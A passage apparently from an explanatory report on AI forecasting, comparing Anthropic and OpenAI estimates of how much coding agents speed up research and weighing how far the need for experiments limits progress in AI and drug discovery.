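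Staff estimates of productivity also seem too high. A true twelvefold increase in the speed of work would produce almost threefold progress under Ryan Greenblatt's formula, but METR's best guess was about twofold.

OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller effect. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team for three months to keep the best coding agents. If the remaining 60% can do as much with agents as the whole team could without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Greenblatt's formula converts this into progress about 1.2 times as fast. On OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is also about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for leading models since late 2024. The match may be a coincidence, since the two indices differ and agents were already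 helping before August 2025.

The difference between the two companies may be real, because Anthropic's estimate includes powerful unreleased models. Either way, a forecaster who uses Anthropic's figures will expect automated research years earlier than one who uses OpenAI's.

### How far do experiments limit the pace?

The need for experiments is the best reason to expect science to advance more slowly than AI, but checking ideas can be slow even without a laboratory. On 25 November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published 83 pages on an approach to quantum gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. Other physicists are still debating it, and no program can check whether it describes the real world.

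Epoch, by contrast, argues that having many promising ideas would give people strong incentives, and more money, to remove the obstacles. Companies could build more automated laboratories, and better predictions could help them avoid many failed experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel appears to expect a large effect eventually. The median expert predicted that AI-discovered drugs would make up 25% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States by 2040. Superforecasters, who usually expect less from AI than the experts do, predicted 45%. But a quarter of the experts expected 10% or less, and another quarter expected 50% or more.

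The need for physical experiments explains little of the gap between forecasts of AGI in 2027 and in 2050, because neither the AI Futures Project's definitions nor the panel's require AI to do laboratory work. AI research mostly needs experiments on computers, which can finish in hours or days. A forecaster can therefore expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and still doubt that many drugs designed by those AIs will be on sale before the late 2030s.
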